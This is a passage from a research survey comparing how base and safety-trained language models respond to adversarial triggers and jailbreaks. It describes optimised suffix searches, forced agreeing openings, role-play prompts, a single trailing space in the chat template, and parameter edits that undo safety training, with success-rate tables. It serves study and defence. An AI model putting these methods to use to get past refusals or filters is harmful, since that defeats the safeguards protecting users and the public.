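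Lin and colleagues also compared base and chat models by checking how the base model ranked each token in the chat model's replies. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed most near the start of a reply, and on words that set its tone or introduce a warning, such as "however" and "cannot". So the base model can usually continue a refusal once one has begun, but it is less likely to begin one.

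The two groups used different models, formats and scoring methods, which may explain the apparent conflict between the score of 1.57 and base models that refuse half of all harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably, so a refusal rate describes a base model in a particular format. This sensitivity can also be used for misuse. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can shift a base model called Olmo from refusing to complying.

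### Putting safety into pretraining

The refusals that Kissane and colleagues found may be accidental. Other researchers have produced safer base models deliberately, starting with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained it on 3.32 billion tokens of general text. A classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers placed a "good" marker before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They call this conditional training. For sentences x¹ to xⁿ with markers c¹ to cⁿ, the model learns to maximise

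log p(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

The model is trained to predict the next token as usual, on text with the markers added. It still learns from the abusive sentences, but as text that follows a "bad" marker. When the model was started with the "good" marker, its samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 after standard pretraining. In the mixture view, the "good" marker is very strong evidence for the well-behaved component, and Korbak and colleagues put it at the start of every prompt.

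They then tested how well this held up against an adversary, using a second language model, InstructGPT, to write prompts meant to draw out offensive replies. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT wrote 20 new prompts, using earlier prompts as examples and favouring the most successful. The conditionally trained model stayed far less toxic than the standard one, by up to a factor of ten. But its toxicity scores kept rising from round to round with no clear plateau, so a more persistent adversary would probably have done better. InstructGPT's prompts were readable, so the experiment does not show how the model would respond to a nonsense trigger.

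In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a wider mix of methods on models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for safety and had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which a harmful request receives a polite refusal, and turned those dialogues into short pieces of moral education. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure can discard the continuations most likely to be followed by the tag.

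Before any chat training, the standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. Maini and colleagues call these attack success rates, but the prompts were plain ones that nobody had optimised against the model, so the figures are closer to base rates. After chat training that included refusals, both kinds of model complied with almost none of the harmful requests. The difference returned after a little further training on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often models with successively richer pretraining text complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

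| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8 |
| Safest text plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The above plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0 |
| The above plus warning tags, with the search that avoids them | about 8 |

Removing harmful text made the model slightly less safe, while adding text about how to handle it made the model much safer. Removing toxic text also did not make a base model harder to attack in the earlier experiment with 4chan posts. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text has no chance to learn how to respond to it.

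In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same methods but started them at different points. Their models trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, with safety material added after that. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. The model that started at 0% saw more safety material than those two but was less safe, so the amount of such material can't be the whole explanation. They also attacked the models with optimised strings, and with ordinary sampling the starting point made no noticeable difference to how often these attacks worked.

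In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested why safe text is not enough. They invented a small world of drugs and effects and trained models on sentences about what each drug does, including its harmful side effects. They removed every sentence that went the other way, from a harmful effect to a drug that causes it. The models then learned to refuse questions asking for such a drug. But when the researchers forced the first words of the reply, the models gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time. The models had inferred the reverse direction from harmless facts, much as the model trained on Ubuntu support chats had composed a threat that nobody in those chats had written.

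As a remedy, Li, Tang and colleagues propose inserting a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after every hundred words or so of pretraining text, and ending the text whenever the verdict is unsafe. The model learns to produce these verdicts about its own output and to stop after an unsafe one. In the invented world, this lowered the rate of harmful answers after a forced opening from 30.6% to 7.6%. The researchers also pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real web text with verdicts added, then gave it chat training that used the same verdicts. It produced harmful answers in response to forced openings and optimised strings less often than a model that went through both stages without verdicts.

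### Removing knowledge

Filtering training data works much better at removing specific knowledge than at preventing toxic language. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions a classifier then reviewed part of what the list had caught. The stricter version removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. They tested the models on a public set of questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but contains little of it. In the harder format, where a model does not see the answer options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

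O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But a filtered model can still answer questions about a dangerous passage in its prompt.

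O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities to explain why toxicity is different. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a developer can remove most of its sources. Insults require no rare information, since a model can assemble them from ordinary words. This is a hypothesis, but it fits Maini and colleagues' finding about safe text. If it is right, filtering alone would not have protected GPT-2 from the 2019 triggers, although it would have lowered the rate of toxic text after ordinary prompts.

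Some filtering of pretraining data is now common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual and other unsuitable material before pretraining Beam. O'Brien and colleagues list several other developers who mention filtering, but none explains precisely what they removed or how much.

### What there is to break

Before any chat training, all these models had the same objective as GPT-2, so we cannot infer from the objective whether a base model has safety behaviour. That depends on its training text, and on whether somebody chose that text to produce such behaviour.

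An attack can make a model trained with conditional training fail at its own objective. In the training text, every sentence straight after a "good" marker had met the classifier's threshold. If a trigger makes the model write abuse there, the abuse is a bad prediction, so the model is no longer only continuing what it learned. Attacks on Maini and colleagues' models can also meet the definition of a jailbreak that Wei and colleagues use for chatbots. The developers deliberately wrote refusals into the corpus, so a modified prompt that gets an answer to a request the base model otherwise declines has overcome behaviour they trained into it.

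LLaMA 1 and Pythia sometimes refuse requests, although nobody trained them to. A researcher can therefore show that a modified prompt turned a refusal into an answer, but the prompt has only changed the model's prediction about what sort of assistant is speaking. The developers of these models put no safety behaviour into them, but the models still show some. For Gemma 2 and other models pretrained on filtered or synthetic text, it is doubtful even that the developers put none in.

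GPT-2 best fits the premise that base models have no safety behaviour. OpenAI excluded some forums from its training corpus but added no markers, refusals or moral lessons. GPT-2 might decline an occasional harmful request in a dialogue, as Pythia does, but the 2019 experiments could not have shown this because the trigger contains neither a request nor an assistant to refuse it.

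## How does attacking a model trained to refuse differ?

A trigger for GPT-2 only has to make abusive text likely. A chatbot usually refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, so an attack has to turn that refusal into an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The base version gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the chat version to none. The chat version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". An experimenter can use these refusals as a control, which GPT-2 could not provide.

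### What the attack has to change

Zou and colleagues leave the harmful request as it is and search for a string to add after it. The search looks for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, as in "Sure, here is" followed by the thing requested. The loss to minimise is

−log p(agreeing opening | request, added string)

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger by minimising a loss over thirty racist sentences, with no request in the prompt. The trigger had to supply both a subject and a hostile tone, and it worked badly without a suitable noun at the end. The string that Zou and colleagues look for doesn't have to supply either, because the request already names the subject. It only has to make the first few words of the reply agree to the request, since the model usually goes on to answer after that.

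The target opening has to restate the request because the search could otherwise get "Sure" from the model with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Success therefore means answering one particular request, while in the GPT-2 experiment any racist passage counted.

Zou and colleagues point out that another advantage of this setting is that researchers don't have to restrict the words an attack may use, whereas they do with film reviews. No added text should make the model answer a request that no context would excuse.

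### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its reply with cheerful agreement. The model obeys because the instruction looks harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so pretraining then makes an answer more likely than a refusal.

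Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the required opening to "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. They also tried a prompt that forbids the words refusals usually contain. When they reversed its rules to encourage apologies, the prompt no longer produced restricted behaviour on any request. The results therefore depended on what the instructions said, not only on how strange the prompt was.

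The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, which arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns from the web to follow instructions in some unusual encodings, but its developers have probably never trained it to refuse harmful requests written that way, so it answers them as if they were harmless. Wei and colleagues inferred this from the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, without examining the models' training data. Their attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of test requests, including all 32 that they had adapted from the developers' own safety tests.

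Neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalisation can arise in GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on a single loss, so it has no second objective to compete with the first. If a prompt tells GPT-2 to begin with "Absolutely!", the model has no trained tendency to obey, and it treats the instruction as the start of a document. Mismatched generalisation requires safety training that covers less than pretraining does, and GPT-2 had no safety training. Its response to a nonsense trigger may well be a failure to generalise from web text to gibberish, but that failure doesn't involve safety training.

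Wei and colleagues expect that making models larger will not solve either problem by itself. A larger model still has the conflict between its training goals, and it learns more from pretraining that its safety training may not cover.

### The same attacks on GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran the same automated attacks on models with and without safety training, using two existing search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA generalises the method behind the 2019 triggers and outperforms it. Each test began with a harmless conversation between a person and an assistant. The attack could add 30 tokens to the user's message, either before the question, far from the reply, or after it, near the reply. The attacker could not change the marker that the software then inserted to open the assistant's turn. The goal was to make the model produce a chosen toxic phrase of one to three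 tokens. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | ARCA, far from reply | ARCA, near reply | GBDA, far from reply | GBDA, near reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67 | 84 | 12 | 16 |
| LLaMA | 2 | 61 | 1 | 10 |
| Vicuna | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-2 and Vicuna differ in size, training text and much else, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of safety training. It is more useful to compare LLaMA with Vicuna, its chat version. When the adversarial tokens were near the reply, ARCA's success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaMA as trained to chat, although Meta released it as a base model, but they agree that nobody had tried to align it.

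This drop probably overstates the effect of refusal training. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which taught it to be polite as well as to refuse. A polite assistant is unlikely to swear at a user even if it hasn't learned to refuse requests, and the test measured only whether the toxic words appeared.

Vicuna was no harder to attack than LLaMA when the attack tokens were far from the reply. ARCA's success rate had already fallen from 67% on GPT-2 to 2% on LLaMA, even though LLaMA has no refusal training. One possible reason is that a stronger base model attends more to the question between the tokens and the reply, but the experiment doesn't test this.

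Carlini and colleagues warned that the low figures for Vicuna might reflect weak attacks, and a separate check on GPT-2 supported this warning. Zou and colleagues confirmed it within weeks, using a search that considers changes at every position in the string at each step. Each search used a string of 20 tokens to make the model either reproduce a particular harmful text, 16 tokens long on average, or make a reasonable attempt at a harmful request. The table gives the percentage of successes on 100 cases of each kind.

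| Model | Search | Exact harmful text | Compliance with a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 |
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt, an older method | 25 | 95 |
| Vicuna 7B | Zou and colleagues' method | 88 | 99 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Zou and colleagues' method | 57 | 56 |

The older AutoPrompt search made Vicuna produce exact text only 25% of the time, but it got Vicuna to comply with requests 95% of the time. So part of the difference between Carlini and colleagues' 8% and the 99% here comes from the goal. Getting Vicuna to comply with a request takes much less control over its output than making it produce exact text.

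Llama 2's chat version, which Meta gave more thorough safety training, was harder to attack. Even so, the 56% success rate probably reflects the limits of the search more than the model's resistance. When Zou and colleagues optimised one string for 25 requests at once, it worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 new ones. Strings that worked on most requests therefore existed, but the search for a string to fit one request often missed them.

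### People as attackers

Automated searches exploit a model's internal parameters, but most people who try to misuse a chatbot can only talk to it. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to make Anthropic's models "behave badly" in open-ended conversation, which is one form of what the field calls red teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which model they had. Each size came in four versions:

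- a plain language model, shown one example conversation so that it would reply as an assistant
- the same model with 14 example conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
- a version that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to earn high ratings from that scoring model

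For each attempt, the workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the scoring model rated how harmless the worst reply was. By the scoring model's ratings, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three versions showed no trend with size. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

The trend for the RLHF models is only moderate evidence that refusal training benefits from scale. The researchers trained those models to score well with the same kind of model that later graded them, so larger models may do better partly because they learned more about what earns a high score. The human ratings are also noisy. When other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

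By either measure, the 14 example conversations made a model little or no harder to attack. This is surprising because Lin and colleagues later found that a prompt of this kind made the base version of Llama 2 answer a fixed list of harmful requests much more safely. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed requests are less adversarial than people who adapt to each reply. On the mixture view, the examples are evidence that a harmless assistant is speaking, and a persistent attacker can outweigh them with evidence of another kind of speaker.

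The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack at every size, mainly because they tended to be evasive. The RLHF models had a weakness that didn't appear in the crowdworkers' conversations. When the researchers informally asked one to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of abuse that people post there.

### A few tokens deep

Qi and colleagues measured how far into a reply safety training changes a model. They took harmful answers to their 330 instructions and fed them, one token at a time, to a chat model and the base model it came from. At each position k they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

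KL( chat(· | request, first k − 1 tokens) ‖ base(· | request, first k − 1 tokens) )

The divergence is zero when the chat and base models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

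One can see how it arises by splitting the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. In the extreme case, the model never starts the answer on its own but would complete it with certainty if someone supplied that token. Such a model would look perfectly safe in ordinary testing.

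Two further experiments fit this account. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models. Qi and colleagues then forced Llama 2's chat version to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer. It gave harmful replies 42.1% of the time after 5 tokens and 57.0% after 40, not far below the base model's 68.6%.

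Ordinary training provides little signal for changing the model's predictions of later tokens. People who write example answers don't usually start a harmful one and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, developers reward or penalise text that the model itself produces, and a model that always opens with a refusal produces no half-finished harmful answers for them to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues that the gradient concentrates on the tokens that begin the refusal, because the base model already continues a refusal well and the loss on the later tokens is therefore small from the start.

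To see whether deeper training helps, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts to give a harmful answer and then breaks off to refuse. When the first 40 tokens of a reply were forced, the rate of harmful replies dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. The search of Zou and colleagues succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same instructions, down from 36.5%, so the model was still far from secure. On a general test of usefulness, it beat a reference model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8%.

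### Is the difference only one of degree?

Someone who denies that the GPT-2 trigger was an attack can use shallow alignment to answer those who say that jailbreaks are attacks. If refusal training changes the base model's distribution only slightly, most of that distribution remains. A jailbreak then does what the trigger did, locating the region of learned text that contains what the attacker wants. GPT-2 had no refusal training, so on this view the two cases differ only in degree.

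Wolf and colleagues formalize this. In their mixture, safety training reduces the weight of the ill-behaved component, but a prompt can still bring that component back unless its weight reaches zero. They also prove that an operator's standing instructions offer only finite protection, and that picking the best-behaved of several replies does not guarantee safety. Consistent with this last result, Ganguli and colleagues' models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to attack but still produced harmful ones.

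We can also compare the effects in bits, as with the original trigger. Llama 2's chat version gave harmful answers to 1.5% of requests without an attack in one set of tests, and to 36.5% under the search attack of Zou and colleagues in a different set. That raises the odds by a factor of about 38, or 5.2 bits, compared with 6.4 bits for the GPT-2 trigger. The similar size doesn't show that the two strings work in the same way.

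An experiment on GPT-2 itself provides better support. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained the 345M model, to which the original trigger had transferred, to be less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred text and lowers that of a rejected one. On 1,199 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, the model's Perspective API toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

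Lee and colleagues had earlier found vectors among the model's parameters that make toxic words more likely when something activates them. DPO left those vectors almost unchanged, and the model learned to avoid activating them. The researchers could undo the training by making the vectors easy to activate again. So even after this training, GPT-2 still had the ability to write toxic text, as the reply predicts. (Like Wolf and colleagues, they cite the 2019 trigger paper as evidence that alignment is fragile.)

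In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced models to open their replies with agreement, then intervened inside the models to cut off the opening's influence. In a base model with no safety training, this lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while a matched control intervention left it at 64%. The forced opening therefore influences a base model in much the same way as a refusal-trained one. Kwon concludes that this influence is a general feature of predicting text and isn't specific to suppressing safety training.

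Role-play jailbreaks also seem to move the model to a different region. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that runs from its assistant persona towards other characters. When a prompt told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of insider information, the model's activations started far from the assistant end. Ordinary requests for explanations and how-to advice later brought them back. Janus would say that the prompt had called up a different simulacrum.

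### What refusal training changes inside a model

These findings are mostly about what a model does once it has started to comply, and less about what made it refuse. Models trained to refuse represent in their activations whether a request is harmful and, separately, whether to refuse it. They have a connection between the two that GPT-2 never had. According to the review in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial strings suppress the refusal direction, and later work found jailbreaks that weaken refusal without reversing the model's judgement that the request is harmful.

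*HARC* (2026) reports that attacks differ in which representation they disturb. A well-known role-play jailbreak suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. A method that rewrites requests automatically did roughly the opposite, and an attack that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both. Kwon found a similar split with forced openings, where a simple classifier reading the model's activations detected harm as reliably on requests the model answered as on those it refused.

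When a model trained to refuse detects that a request is harmful but answers anyway, the attack has broken the link between detection and refusal. Lee and colleagues showed that GPT-2 also had internal features connected with toxicity, but nobody had trained it to refuse in response to them, so the 2019 trigger had no such link to break.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, express this mathematically. Treat the prompt as a list of numbers X, as the model does internally, and let G be the direction in which a small change to X moves the model fastest from refusing towards answering. Some changes to X also alter how harmful the model takes the request to be. Remove from G everything that lies along those directions, and call the rest R:

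R = P(G)

where P is the projection onto the changes that leave the perceived harm as it is. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, R would be zero. Wherever R is not zero, somebody can push the model towards answering while it still reads the request as harmful. Chen and colleagues argue that removing such directions everywhere conflicts with keeping the model useful, although the proof depends on assumptions about how models represent harm. Text also comes in whole tokens, so a nonzero R does not guarantee that a suitable string exists.

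Other evidence shows that safety training reorganises more than the opening of a reply. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters that matter for writing harmful answers but little for ordinary tasks. They set only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters to zero, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Jailbroken models then gave far fewer harmful answers and largely kept their general abilities. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers. Parameters found with malware requests also mattered for hate speech and other unrelated harms.

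This separation was much weaker in the base versions of the same models. Orgad and colleagues tracked it through the training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. After pretraining and instruction tuning, most of the effect came from refusals and disappeared when the researchers disabled them. From the DPO stage onwards, removing the parameters reduced harmful answers even when the model could not refuse. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed no separation once the researchers disabled refusals. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general.

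So the claim that safety training only thinly covers the base distribution is roughly right about the model's behaviour but wrong about its internals. A more distinct mechanism is not necessarily safer. Wolf and colleagues estimate that unwanted behaviour is more distinct in Llama 2's chat version than in its base version, and their theorem implies that a shorter prompt is then enough to elicit it. Orgad and colleagues likewise describe refusal as a gate that safety training builds without changing the abilities behind it.

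The reply is strongest about what happens after the refusal is gone, when a jailbroken chatbot and a triggered GPT-2 both continue text in keeping with its opening. Kwon's control shows that this doesn't depend on safety training. The reply fails for the earlier step of turning a refusal into an answer, because that means defeating a response that a developer trained into the model, even if the layer of refusals is thin. The layer's thickness affects how hard the attack is, which is a matter of degree. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this difficulty as the gap between the unsafe behaviour an attacker can bring out of a safety-trained model and the most unsafe behaviour possible. A large gap means the model resists well. GPT-2 has no safe objective from which to measure such a gap.

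### Where current models stand

Shallow alignment also appears in newer models than those in which Qi and colleagues found it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports the same pattern in two safety-trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The two models' predictions either stayed close to the base model's throughout or drifted back towards them as the reasoning went on.

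Newer training methods affect more of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of DPO suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, on average across three models. It also made forced openings less effective. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model far from its base version throughout its replies to harmful requests, with little change on other tasks. But distance from the base model is only an indirect sign of safety, because a model can differ from its base version in many ways that don't stop an attack.

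A refusal-trained model may also still recognise harm deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through replies and read the model's activations there. The longer a harmful reply had run, the more clearly those activations marked it as harmful, although activations at ordinary words in the reply gave a much weaker signal. A model can therefore recognise that a reply is harmful and still continue it, and developers could use the marker to make the model stop.

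Most of these results come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Companies that host chatbots can also filter inputs and outputs, so an attacker may have to get past a filter as well as the model's refusals. In 2023, Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface had such a filter, and a word game in an earlier message seemed to bypass it.

Stronger safety training makes harmful answers less common but doesn't eliminate them, and it makes the remaining failures harder to measure. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) compared models with weaker and stronger safety training, using one to five samples per prompt. The strongly trained models produced harmful output much less often, so estimates of their failure rates were based on few cases and were less stable. With GPT-2, 100 samples were enough to show the trigger's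 effect, but if an attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 100 samples will usually contain no successes.

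## What do the GPT-2 results show about robustness?

Robustness means keeping to a stated behaviour on the worst input an attacker could choose, and not only on typical ones. If 𝒳 is the set of inputs open to the attacker, the quantity to estimate is

worst-case failure rate = max over x ∈ 𝒳 of P(the model breaks the stated behaviour | x)

Nobody can calculate this maximum for a language model, because 𝒳 is too large to try in full. An attack searches a small part of 𝒳 and keeps the worst input it finds, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum. If the attack fails, the true maximum could still be anything up to 100%.

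A claim about robustness therefore has to specify the behaviour and how hard somebody searched for inputs that break it. It also has to include the base rate, because some models often break the behaviour without any attack. The 2019 experiment on GPT-2 had a serious search and a usable base rate. Its weak point was the behaviour, because nobody had tried to lower the rate of toxic text that the search raised.

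### One extra space

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) shows why the base rate matters. A chat program puts each user's message into a template, a fixed text that labels the speakers and ends where the reply should begin. The researchers discovered by accident that adding one space to the end of the template made the chat model Vicuna answer harmful requests. They tried the space on other models with 100 of the requests that Zou and colleagues had used. The table gives the percentage of replies they counted as harmful.

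| Model | Ordinary template | Space added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 73 | 84 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 |

The model names are incomplete. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the first three are Falcon-7B-Instruct, Vicuna 1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which are all tuned to follow instructions or chat. The Llama-7B entry links to Meta's base model, so that row doesn't belong in a comparison of chat models.

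The space accounts for nearly all of Vicuna's 100% success rate but only a small part of Falcon's 84%. Falcon answered 73 of the 100 requests with its ordinary template, so the space added 11 and could not have added more than 27. Vicuna refused 97 requests without the space and none with it. The odds of a harmful reply from Falcon rose from 2.7 to 5.3, which is about one bit on the scale used for the GPT-2 trigger. Vicuna's odds rose by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits, even if its true rate with the space is 97%. Falcon's gain is also less certain, since an appendix to the preprint gives 87% for what appears to be the same test.

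Llama 2's zeros show only that it resists this particular change. Zou and colleagues did break it with their search.

The scoring was rough. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and when they checked 80 replies by hand they agreed with 74 of the labels. The list wrongly marked some gibberish and refusals in Chinese as harmful. One reply printed as a success is a fake news story in which the moon lands on the White House. The list also contains common fragments such as "As an", so it can count an ordinary answer as a refusal, which may partly explain why the base model scored only 1%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) makes the general point that the measured strength of a defence depends on how researchers define and detect success.

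Lin, Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, which gave harmful replies to 19% of the requests with nothing added and to 14% when they added "Sure". Anyone who saw only the 14% figure would think that a weak attack had worked on one request in seven, when it had done no better than sending the requests unchanged. Some definitions of attack success cause the same confusion. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines the attack success rate as one minus the share of safe replies. On plain harmful requests, 54.8% of the replies from DeepSeek-7B-Chat were safe, so by that definition the attack success rate was 45% without any attack. For Qwen-7B-Chat it was 0%.

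The space seems to work because of what the models learned in pretraining. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. In 10,000 web documents, Lin, Brown and colleagues found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. Vicuna, given the extra space, began 82% of its replies with a number, which usually opens a list, and a reply that opens as a list rarely turns into a refusal. Llama 2 may be immune because it begins every reply with a space, so its safety training probably covered that case. To test this, the researchers trained two copies of Vicuna further on 1,000 example answers, adding a space before each answer for one copy only. Given the extra space, that copy produced harmful replies 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other.

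### Does GPT-2 show that aligned models are fragile?

Lee and colleagues cite the 2019 trigger paper to support the claim that people can easily undo or jailbreak alignment. Readers who know only the citation would assume that the trigger overcame a safeguard, but GPT-2 had no safeguards.

Lee and colleagues' own experiment comes much closer to supporting the claim. To make the text pairs for DPO, they let GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences normally for the acceptable text and used Dathathri and colleagues' steering method to generate the toxic text. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and more than halved the model's toxicity score.

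They then undid the training by making GPT-2's toxic vectors easy to activate again. Part of each layer in the model computes a sum of this form:

output = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the model's activation at that point, σ is a function that passes on positive numbers and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, and vᵢ is a vector that the layer adds in proportion to how well x matches another vector, kᵢ. The toxic vectors are some of the vᵢ. DPO had barely changed them or their kᵢ, but many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted x so that it no longer matched those kᵢ. Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the kᵢ by ten, so that even a weak match had a strong effect. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same.

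This gives a comparison that the 2019 work lacked. The model had been trained to avoid toxic text, we know how toxic it was before and after, and the reversal removed the avoidance. But Lee and colleagues reversed the training by editing parameters, which a person who can only type prompts cannot do. To find out whether DPO protects GPT-2 from triggers, one would run the 2019 search separately on the original and DPO versions, and measure how often each writes toxic text after plain prompts and after its own trigger. If the search worked equally well on both, DPO would have reduced how often the model writes toxic text after plain prompts without making it more robust.

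Base rates matter for this kind of reversal too. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) applied two methods of removing safety training to six newer models. The methods lowered refusal rates by 74.4% and 62.3% in the instruction-tuned models, but by only 29.3% and 45.3% in the reasoning models. The reasoning models refused less often to begin with, so their smaller drops don't show that they are more robust.

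### Does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A low attack success rate does not show that a model is robust, either. When Carlini and colleagues attacked Vicuna with existing search methods in 2023, the best of them, ARCA, succeeded at most 8% of the time. That result alone could not show whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

To decide, they built test cases with known solutions. They put a short sequence of tokens in front of a Wikipedia passage, trying every possible sequence, or a million random ones where there were too many, and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama", for example, but if the text before it is "The first name [", it may close the bracket instead. The researchers picked continuations that came up about once in a million sequences and asked each attack to find any sequence that produced them. They had already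 found one by brute force, so a perfect attack would score 100%. They also let the attacks use more tokens than the known solution. The table gives the percentage of cases solved.

| Tokens allowed, relative to the known solution | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| Twice as many | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Five times as many | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Ten times as many | 30.6 | 9.5 |

On these cases, a failed search is very weak evidence that no solution exists. ARCA always fails when there is no solution, but it also fails 88.9% of the time when there is one. A failure therefore favours "no solution" by a factor of only 1/0.889, or 1.12 (0.17 bits).

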